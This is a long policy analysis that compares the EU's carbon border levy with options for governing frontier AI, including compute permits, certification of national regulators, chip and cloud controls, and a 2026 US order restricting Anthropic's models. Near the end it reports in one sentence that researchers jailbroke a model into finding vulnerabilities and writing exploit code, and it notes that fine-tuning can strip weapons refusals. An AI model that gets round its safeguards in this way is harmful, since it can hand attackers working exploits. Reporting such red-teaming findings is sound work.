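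Foreign governments have a reason to respond with carbon prices of their own. In the steel example, a government that raised its price from €20 to €75 would collect the €11,000 that otherwise goes to Europe. The Commission counts 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28 per cent of world emissions, and credits CBAM with encouraging the trend. But the Commission is judging its own policy, and some of these systems predate CBAM, including South Korea's, which dates from 2015, and China's national market, which opened in 2021. The link is more plausible for Türkiye, the second-largest supplier of covered goods by tonnage (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*).

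The United Kingdom will start its own version of the EU's levy on 1 January 2027, and Australia, Brazil, Canada and Taiwan have said they are considering one. The British version will cost importers much less than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026).

The best evidence on companies comes from a study of Indian steel exporters that the Commission cites. Firms with emissions near or below the EU average kept their sales volumes steady and raised prices by 2 to 3 per cent. Prices at high-emission firms fell by around 9 per cent, so buyers already distinguish between clean and dirty steel.

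That does not mean producers have cut emissions. An exporting country can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions. Rerouting is easiest for a country that sells little to Europe. Only about 4 per cent of China's steel exports go to the EU, according to Wang, so a few clean mills could supply them. The Indian study doesn't show how common this is, since the cleaner firms raised prices without selling more. Silva (2026) reported in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows* that an adviser at the consultancy EY said in November that the British and EU levies were already reshaping steel trade. That change could reflect cleaner production or only rerouting.

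The EU has also been closing a gap that lets manufacturers avoid the levy on steel by making the steel into washing machines abroad and exporting those to the EU. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the levy, from 2028, to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium. Silva (2026), in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, reports that this would raise the value of covered imports from about €111 billion to €265 billion.

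### The political response

China, India and Brazil have all condemned the levy as protectionist. Wang finds that their opposition has been mostly rhetorical, with few or no countermeasures aimed at CBAM. This is partly because little is at stake for now. Moore (2026), in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*, cites an estimate that the levy will cost China's economy a few hundred million dollars. Exporters have also raised legal objections and complained of the burden on poorer countries, and resistance may grow as the EU adds products.

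The United States has pressed for exemptions instead. It has no federal carbon price, so most American exporters have nothing to deduct. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the Commission noted American concerns about smaller businesses and committed to work on additional flexibility in applying CBAM. The EU has given way to strong objections from foreign governments before, when it scaled back its extension of emissions trading to international flights.

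Members of the US Congress have also proposed border charges. One bill, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, would charge imports but not American producers. Because there would be no domestic charge to adjust for, it would be a tariff that varies with pollution rather than a border adjustment.

### What an AI charge could measure

An AI border adjustment would run into the same difficulty, because no government charges developers a price for risk. Where safety rules exist, they require testing and documentation and delay releases, and a border charge would have to put a monetary value on those burdens. The EU's AI Act has no such charge and instead applies the same duties to domestic and foreign models sold in Europe. An adjustment would matter only if a government preferred to admit models that had not met its rules in exchange for a fee, or wanted to cover imported goods made with such models.

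| What the charge measures | Unit | Where a state could collect it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Cloud companies, or the developer's declaration | Train a small model on a larger one's answers, or do more of the calculation after training |
| Money saved on safety work | Euros | Tax returns or company accounts | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work |
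| Absence of a safety case | One model version | The regulator that admits models to the market | File a weak case, or change the model after approval |
| AI used in making a product | Share of the product's cost, or each unapproved model used | Customs | Leave the model out of the paperwork |

**Training compute** is the closest AI equivalent to a ton of carbon because a regulator can count it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate it before they build a model and that data-centre operators may be able to confirm it. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that cloud companies should have legal duties in AI regulation, which could include reporting a customer's compute use. But if the developer trained the model abroad, the records are abroad too, and the importing state may have to rely on the developer's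 own account of them.

The deeper problem is that compute measures a model's size and not the care that went into it, whereas a carbon price charges for the carbon dioxide that does the damage. At €1 per billion billion operations, the developer of a model trained on 10²⁵ operations would pay €10 million, whether it had tested the model for a year or not at all. The California report adds that algorithms improve so quickly that any fixed figure soon goes out of date, and that compute is a poor guide to risk because it ignores how people use the model.

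Charging for money saved on safety work fits the economic purpose better, since it would cancel a careless rival's advantage. Suppose a European developer spends €40 million on testing a model and a foreign rival spends €10 million, saving €30 million. That saving doesn't grow with sales, as a steelworks' emissions do, because a developer tests a model once, however many customers it has. If a fifth of the rival's customers are in the EU, the EU might charge it a fifth of the saving, or €6 million, but the rival would keep the other €24 million unless other countries did the same. If several countries each charged the full €30 million, the rival would pay for the same saving several times.

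Low spending is also weak evidence of carelessness. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. Judged by spending, a developer that automated its testing well would then look more negligent than one that wasted money on consultants.

A charge for the **absence of a safety case** would follow the safety rule most closely, but it would let developers pay to ignore the rule. If waiting six months for approval costs a developer €200 million and the fee is €50 million, the developer pays and releases the model without approval. If the fee is €500 million, no one pays it and the charge works as a ban. Developers also change their models after release, so an approval given in March may not cover the model on sale in June.

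Charging for AI used in making a product would resemble the extension of CBAM to washing machines and car parts. The EU chose those products by three tests. Carbon-related costs had to reach at least 5 per cent of the product's total cost, imports at least 10 per cent of the EU market, and the emissions from making the product at least 150,000 tons. The cost of AI safety rules would probably not come near 5 per cent for any ordinary manufactured good. An inspector can weigh the steel in a washing machine but could not tell from the machine whether an AI model had helped to design it. Any European manufacturers that had used the same model would also have to pay.

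### Why safety may need a threshold

A price works well for carbon because one ton does the same damage as another. A steelworks that emits a ton too many does little harm, and another factory can make up for it by emitting a ton less. Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI is closer to a weakest-link problem, so extra testing by one developer does not make up for another's carelessness.

A price would also require a good estimate of the danger. If a model could cause €100 billion of harm, the expected harm is €1 billion at a 1 per cent chance and €100 million at a 0.1 per cent chance. Testers cannot reliably tell those two cases apart, so the charge could be wrong by a factor of ten. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators are unsure of firms' costs and damage rises steeply beyond some point, they generally do better to limit the quantity than to set a price.

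A threshold gives a developer who has passed it no further reason to improve. For harms that are small, frequent and easy to count, such as faulty advice to customers, a charge or a duty to compensate may work better. The reason to use a threshold is that a few models could do damage no payment would repair.

Existing rules already use compute in this way, to decide which developers face extra obligations. The EU presumes that models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests extra scrutiny above 10²⁶, including risk assessment before training starts, with the threshold rising over time so that it covers only a few training runs. The California report concludes that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. But a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper warns that rules tied to a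 model's characteristics may soon go out of date, since much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

A workable border rule for AI would therefore look more like the rules for imported medicines than like CBAM. Compute would determine which models needed a safety case, and a regulator would admit or refuse each one.

### A model crosses no customs post

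CBAM also depends on goods physically entering the EU. Customs officers can hold steel at the port until the importer has the right papers. But an AI model can run on a server abroad while its answers reach European users as ordinary internet traffic, without passing through customs.

A state could still make somebody inside its territory responsible, as CBAM does with importers. This could be the European business that buys access to the model, the cloud company that runs it, or the app store that offers it. The EU already collects value-added tax from foreign companies that sell digital services to its residents, so it has some experience charging sellers with no office there. Providers of free chatbots are harder to charge because no money changes hands. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run a copy without dealing with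 a seller.

A border rule on AI services can protect domestic developers from unfair competition far better than it can protect the public from criminals, because criminals don't have to buy from an approved supplier.

### Tradable permits for compute

One proposal would first create the missing domestic price. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes that a regulator limit the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits for their share and could trade them. An independent evaluation of each developer's safeguards would set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits it needed. Inspectors would audit at random, and penalties would rise for repeat offences.

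Suppose two developers each plan a run of 20 units, and a permit costs €1 million. Evaluators give the developer with good safeguards a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 10 permits, and give the other a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 30. The second developer pays €20 million more, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on better safeguards. A permit scheme like this can recover from a bad start, as the EU's carbon market did. The EU gave out too many allowances at first and prices crashed, but after regulators tightened the limit, emissions in the covered industries fell to about 47 per cent below their starting level.

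Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. The other problems he lists include deciding which runs are high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting a run into pieces below the threshold, and keeping governments from using the monitoring to spy on private research. Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it without judging a model's safety, but setting the multiplier requires that judgement. A rich developer with poor safeguards could also buy the 30 permits, so the scheme would still need a minimum standard.

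Larsen and colleagues propose instead that countries agree to limit their total production of computing hardware and robots, with governments auctioning the permits, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). This limit would be harder to evade by splitting up training runs. It could also be easier to police, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But the plan depends on the agreement between countries that border measures are meant to bring about. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit only the computing used to run models for consumers, on the grounds that a limit on all computing would hold back research. Its aim is efficiency, and a developer could still train a dangerous model without a permit.

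If only one country adopted Christoph's permits, developers could train elsewhere, so that country would need a border adjustment. The permits would at least provide a price on which to base it. The full charge for importing the second developer's model would be 30 permits, less whatever the developer had paid for compute permits at home. The country would have to decide whether to demand the full charge or only a share proportional to its part of the model's sales. If ten countries each demanded all 30 permits, they would charge the developer €300 million for one training run. If they charged by sales, a developer that gave its model away would owe nothing.

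## Certifying jurisdictions instead of firms

If every country reviewed foreign AI models for itself, as many do with medicines, ten new frontier models on sale in thirty countries would need 300 reviews. If whole jurisdictions were certified instead, each state would admit models that had passed through another certified state's system. The ten models would then need ten reviews, each by the developer's home regulator, plus regular audits of the thirty regulators.

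*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in the most detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify the states that met them. IAIO auditors would check whether a state had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states.

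The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that a state builds under its own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues start there because private companies build most frontier models and because arms control is slow and often fails.

### The three licences

States could choose how to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that the IAIO require every member to issue three kinds of licence.

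| What needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Describe the data, training methods and hardware in advance; have the risks evaluated; control access, fine-tuning and copying |
| An AI company | Training above a set amount of compute | Show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document past compliance |
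| A data centre or its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for chips bought, guard against theft, report frontier training, and refuse compute to unlicensed companies and projects |

The data-centre licence supports the other two, because an unlicensed company would struggle to find anywhere to train its models. Trager and colleagues would add liability laws that penalise irresponsible development and release.

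States would have to agree on the thresholds before anyone could audit against them. The figure of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. They also quote a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A state's certificate would therefore confirm only that its regulator makes developers run the tests and acts on the results.

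No state would qualify today under these licences, since neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires them. If members banned uncertified imports at once, they would shut out every foreign frontier model, so the founders would need a transition period.

The IAIO's auditors would examine national regulators, and only those regulators would need to look inside the leading companies. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because governments worry that international inspectors could pass technical secrets to rivals. But the people who write the standards also need to know how developers build the latest models, and the states with the best developers have the most reason to withhold that information. Letting a state recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons would partly solve this problem, though other states would find such a recommendation less persuasive.

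### Enforcement as a condition of certification

Members of a treaty often fail to punish those who break it, because the state that imposes the punishment bears the cost and all the others benefit. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A state would have to write the import ban and the export controls into its own law. If it stopped enforcing them, it would lose its certificate, and the other members would have to treat it as an outsider.

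In a hypothetical example, ten members each lose 3 a year by refusing AI products from an uncertified state, and each gains 1 in safety from its own refusal. Under an ordinary treaty, a member gains 2 by quietly dropping the ban. If certification also gives each member access to the others' AI markets and chips, worth 8 a year, a member that drops the ban loses that access and is 6 worse off, so it keeps the ban. To lift the ban and keep its certificate, it would have to persuade the other members to change the common rules. Enforcement would therefore continue by default, whereas under most treaties governments have to organise to begin it.

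The requirement also prevents indirect imports from uncertified states. If Norway and Canada were both certified but Norway imported models freely from an uncertified state, Norwegian companies could build those models into products and sell the products in Canada. Because Norway has to apply the same ban, Canada only needs to check what arrives directly from uncertified states.

Trager and colleagues accept that states would need more political will to found such a scheme than to found one that only asks members to restrict trade. They warn that if a key state left, the scheme might shrink to that weaker version, "if it survived at all", and that losing a few key markets could be enough to cause this.

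The same figures show why the size of the departing state matters. If a small member leaves, access to the rest might still be worth 7.5, and the ban, which now covers the departed state too, might cost 3.5. Dropping the ban would gain a member 2.5, after subtracting the safety gain of 1, but lose it the 7.5, so no other member leaves. If the departing state accounts for half of the AI trade, access to the rest is worth only 4, and the ban might cost 9 because members also give up that state's models. Even if the safety gain doubles to 2, dropping the ban gains a member 7 and loses it only 4, so others have reason to leave too. Each further departure makes certification worth less to the remaining members.

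The scheme also assumes that the IAIO would be willing to decertify a powerful member. If the United States stopped enforcing its ban, the IAIO would have to withdraw its certificate, and the other members would then have to shut out American models. That would bring back the collective-action problem. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those states to join, but it would also help them protect themselves from decertification. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that in the nuclear system, states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

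A graduated penalty might make the decision easier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes requiring corrections and closer monitoring after a first failure, and suspending the certificate only if the failure continues.

### How aviation and shipping do it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. It publishes the results, but governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign regulators. If it finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States without judging each airline. China accepts foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

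Audits can also lead to outside help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

Aviation is a better precedent for conditional access than for compulsory enforcement. Each government decides whether to stop flights, as Britain did with Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter plane from there crashed in 2015. The American threat works largely because airlines want to fly to the United States, whatever other countries do. The United States also runs its own audits, which shows that a powerful state may not be satisfied with an international certificate. Trager and colleagues expect that some frontier states would want to run their own AI audits too, especially where they have technical knowledge they won't share, and concede that this could make IAIO certification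 less desirable.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is closer to what Trager and colleagues have in mind. It audits states and has no enforcement powers, but ports can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short of key standards. Ships from other countries can also face costly inspections and delays if they have called at that state's ports, which gives their owners a reason to avoid those ports. According to Trager and colleagues, some parts of maritime regulation already require states to put enforcement into domestic law, and this has worked well.

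Officials can stop a plane or ship when it arrives, but they cannot stop a model on a foreign server. Even in shipping, international standards have not ended regulatory arbitrage, since owners still register under flags of convenience. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the international aviation and shipping bodies with combining standards, oversight, incident investigation and audits, but concludes that governments cannot simply copy them for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

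### What the accident and compliance figures support

Trager and colleagues see the success of these bodies as a sign that a similar scheme for AI is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year they give for ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Accidents per passenger therefore fell by a factor of well over 1,000.

It is hard to tell how much ICAO contributed to this. Engines, radar, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved over the same 75 years. Governments signed ICAO's founding convention in December 1944, so the first figure comes from a wartime year in which ICAO had done no work. Almost every country now belongs to ICAO, so there are few non-members for comparison. Trager and colleagues say that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working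 together. A better test would compare countries' accident rates before and after an ICAO audit or an FAA ban.

Trager and colleagues also discuss the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. They report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This figure is more relevant to the IAIO because it suggests governments will change their laws when a bad assessment could hurt them. But it isn't evidence that criminals launder less money, a trend that Trager and colleagues call inherently hard to assess. An AI regulator might likewise satisfy the auditors on paper and still miss a dangerous model, so the researchers would have the IAIO judge results as well as laws, as the FATF does.

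Trade penalties have somewhat better support in a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. The study found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with trade and finance enforcement provisions were the most likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because governments attach trade penalties to goals they already take seriously.

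### A model altered after training

Under the proposed import rules, members would admit a product only if any AI used to make it was trained in a certified state. Suppose a company trains a model in certified France with 10²⁶ operations. A customer in an uncertified state then fine-tunes it, training it a little further on new examples, with 10²³ operations. This may be enough to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons, but is only a tenth of the licensing threshold, and the uncertified state may not require licences anyway. Members would still admit the fine-tuned model if they counted it as trained in France.

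If officials go by where a model was last trained, they will also exclude models with harmless changes, such as one that a hospital has taught its own forms. A company could also disguise an uncertified model by giving it a final round of training in a certified jurisdiction such as France. For goods made in several countries, customs officers usually go by where the goods were last substantially transformed. Fine-tuning might count as substantial if it removed safeguards or added dangerous abilities, but officials would have to test each altered model, which is work that certification was supposed to save them.

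Trager and colleagues deal with part of this through the model licence, which would require developers to guard against impermissible fine-tuning and unauthorised copying. That can work while customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, neither the developer nor its regulator controls what others do with them. A strict certification standard might therefore have to bar companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

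### Code written by an uncertified model

In one place, the proposal applies the import ban to "relevant AI products", and in another, to any product that uncertified AI helped to develop. If programmers used an uncertified model to write some of the code for an accounting program, members might admit the program under the narrower version but would have to refuse it under the broader one.

The broad ban would affect far more trade and give uncertified states a stronger reason to seek certification, but officials could hardly enforce it. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber, can trace wood because each company in the chain holds a certificate and trades with other certified companies. Developers can mark digital files in a similar way, but a programmer can paste in a few lines that a model wrote, edit them, and leave no sign of where they came from. Officials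 would have to rely on what exporters told them, and honest exporters would lose sales that dishonest ones kept.

The ban would also do little for safety in a case like this, since nobody can use an accounting program to make a weapon. The model may have introduced a security flaw, which would matter more in software for a power grid. Members could apply the broad ban to a few sensitive products, such as grid software, and otherwise limit it to models, the services that run them, and products that contain them.

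### A frontier state that refuses

Exclusion is a weaker threat against the states that matter most. If a small state refuses an audit, its AI companies lose most of their foreign market, but if the United States refuses, members have to give up American models and can hardly threaten to cut off its chips. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the Trump administration as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI, and concludes that the hardest problems of oversight need both the United States and China.

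Even a willing government might have no regulator for the IAIO to certify. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists several American agencies with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on releases. It finds a similar problem in China.

The American government can nevertheless stop a model. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. An IAIO auditor would have found that the government had the power to act but no settled procedure for using it.

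Rasser's War on the Rocks article calls for a statutory agency to review models, with a path towards mutual recognition among allies. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Either body would give the IAIO an institution to assess.

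A government may also have reasons not to enforce rules it has adopted. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that the United States, China and other states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. A government with that motive may press its regulator to be lenient with leading developers. How far it can do so depends on the country's politics, and *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that writers on AI treaties too often treat signatories as abstract variables and ignore their differing political structures. The IAIO would be more exposed to lax enforcement than the IAEA, because it would rely on national regulators while the IAEA sends its own inspectors. The IAIO's auditors could refuse to certify a regulator that never blocked a model, but they would struggle to find violations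 it had chosen to overlook.

A state could also accept certification and move its most dangerous project into the military, which the proposal does not cover. Trager and colleagues think military AI needs separate agreements, though they expect civilian rules to influence it because armed forces rely on civilian technology.

### Smaller clubs and later designs

Of the alternatives they discuss, Trager and colleagues consider clubs of aligned states closest to their own plan. Such states would share sensitive information more readily, trust one another's judgement when they couldn't share it, and set up the scheme faster. But states outside the club would have less reason to regard the rules as legitimate or to follow them. The two approaches could coexist, with a minimum standard for everyone and stricter rules among allies. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a few states, since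 the prospect of a smaller group going ahead may help a broader group agree.

The IAIO would be a club in Nordhaus's sense because it would deny trade to outsiders, but any state that met its standards could join. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two other ways of choosing members. Some institutions have fewer members because they bring together like-minded states, as the Global Partnership on AI did around shared democratic values. Others, including those China has proposed, seek as many members as possible, with weaker common rules as a result.

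Several later proposals would replace audits of regulators with closer inspection of developers. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes oversees audits of models, security and company governance, and can pause development. This would depend less on the honesty of any single regulator, but it would revive the fear of leaked secrets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which use international inspectors, as the strongest precedents. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) would go further by prohibiting training above a certain threshold, so no certificate could earn a state permission to host such training.

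*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a lighter arrangement, in which states review one another's rules, as FATF members do, without a formal treaty. Those rules might include know-your-customer duties for cloud companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already provides a rough version of such grading. It places countries in five tiers according to their rules for AI agents, and reserves the top two for those that have also taken regulatory action. An IAIO auditor would also need to know whether that action worked.

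Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China, the two states that would be hardest to move with trade penalties. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right about the incentives, neither state needs an import ban to stay in the agreement, and the agreement's success depends on whether each can check the other. If they are wrong, audits may expose cheating without deterring it, and the agreement would need penalties like those Trager and colleagues propose.

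## Making chips, computing power and frontier models conditional on safety rules

An import ban hurts a developer only once it has something to sell abroad. Suppliers of chips, computing power or finished models can apply pressure earlier, and to developers that never sell abroad. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme backs up its import ban with a ban on chip exports. Other researchers would make control over the supply of such inputs the main means of enforcement. The American government has used supply restrictions since 2022, for its own purposes.

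### The few companies that make AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory, and Japanese firms supply many of the materials. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University compares this chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each item the nuclear supplier states have agreed to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He expects this concentration to last because the chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and rivals have failed to break into it despite the high profits available.

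Export rules could also be narrow. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of the chips made with advanced processes and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without restricting the chips in phones, cars or laptops. Buyers can't rely on a stockpile for long, because each generation of chips falls behind within a few years. A developer that loses its supplier can keep working, but it gradually becomes unable to compete with those that still have one.

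### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards for frontier training and check whether each state's regulator applied them. Members of a linked Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. A state that failed could fix its rules and apply again. China cannot gain access this way under existing American controls, which apply whatever its AI laws require.

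The agreement is meant to prevent what Belfield calls compute havens. Like tax havens, they would attract business by offering less oversight, in this case to developers who want to train frontier models unsupervised. He doubts that chip-making states with their own frontier rules would supply chips to a haven, since it would undercut their companies and might produce a model that endangers their citizens.

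Importing states would join partly out of the same fear of badly secured models trained elsewhere. Belfield adds that once the agreement was in force, even a government that disliked it would want to keep its access to chips. This second motive would be weak for a country that buys a few hundred chips for its universities, because the agreement restricts large quantities. Large buyers without a frontier regulator would be under the most pressure, and Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as two that might resent the agreement.

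He would build the agreement in stages. Chipmakers and the largest buyers would first register every advanced chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Suppliers would then keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be accountable for it. Later chips would carry security features that help show where they are. Members would deny chips to states without certified regulation only in the final stage. The earlier stages also support existing export controls, so governments could start on them without committing to the last.

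Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries, but answers that existing export controls already do. Those controls, however, affect China and a few other states most, whereas a safety condition would apply to every state without an approved regulator. Almost no state has one now, so the agreement would give many more governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

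### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, whereas a chipmaker has little say over how a chip is used once it is sold. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to verify who their largest customers are, record how much compute those customers use, check that they hold any licence the law requires, and refuse service to those who break the rules.

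If the United States alone required this, customers could rent from providers elsewhere. A government that doubted the dangers of AI might advertise its lack of rules, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest a club modelled on access to the American banking system. Foreign banks need that system to handle dollars, and how freely they can use it depends on whether their country follows the FATF's rules against money laundering. Under the proposal, countries could import advanced chips only if they imposed the oversight duties on their cloud companies.

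Banking is an imperfect model because most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorism, but not all of them fear frontier AI. Cloud companies may also have a stake in the customers they are supposed to police, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, so Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny in such cases.

Foreign customers would worry about who read the reports that American cloud companies filed on them. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to America. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American cloud company could report on a French customer to the French government, which would then share some information with Washington. Only allies with a similar scheme would get this arrangement, so it would also reward countries for adopting one.

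The monitoring is partly ready. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* it did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in that test weren't trying to hide their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who do. A customer can also split a job among several providers, or buy its own chips instead of using a provider.

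### America's conditions on chips

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
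| The United States and 18 allies | Japan, Britain, Germany, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Israel, Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, per country up to 2027 |
| States under an arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Practically none |

A middle-tier government could double its chip allocation by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. A company from the same tier that met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting could install up to about 320,000 H100s, or their equivalent, in one country by the end of 2027. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models.

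This graded access, with conditions that an outsider could meet, resembles what Belfield had in mind, but the conditions were meant to stop theft and keep chips from reaching China. A Saudi data centre could have met them even if it trained a model that nobody had tested for danger and Saudi Arabia had no AI regulator.

The rule was never properly tested, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement was slow to come, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than earlier policy had allowed, to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of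 the proceeds.

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but tightened policy again with new restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

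The limit for a data centre, or a linked group of them, is 12 million in total processing performance, the American measure of chip speed. This equals about 760 H100s, which even at full rated speed would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of a frontier training run. The rule therefore also covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. BIS (2026) said it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Malaysian companies would need the licence however strict Malaysia's AI safety laws were.

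### The June 2026 ban on foreign access to models

Developers that run their models on their own servers can withdraw them faster than any chipmaker can recall a chip. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

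A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security without describing the threat. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

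In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that almost nobody could release a new model if the government held every developer to this standard. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

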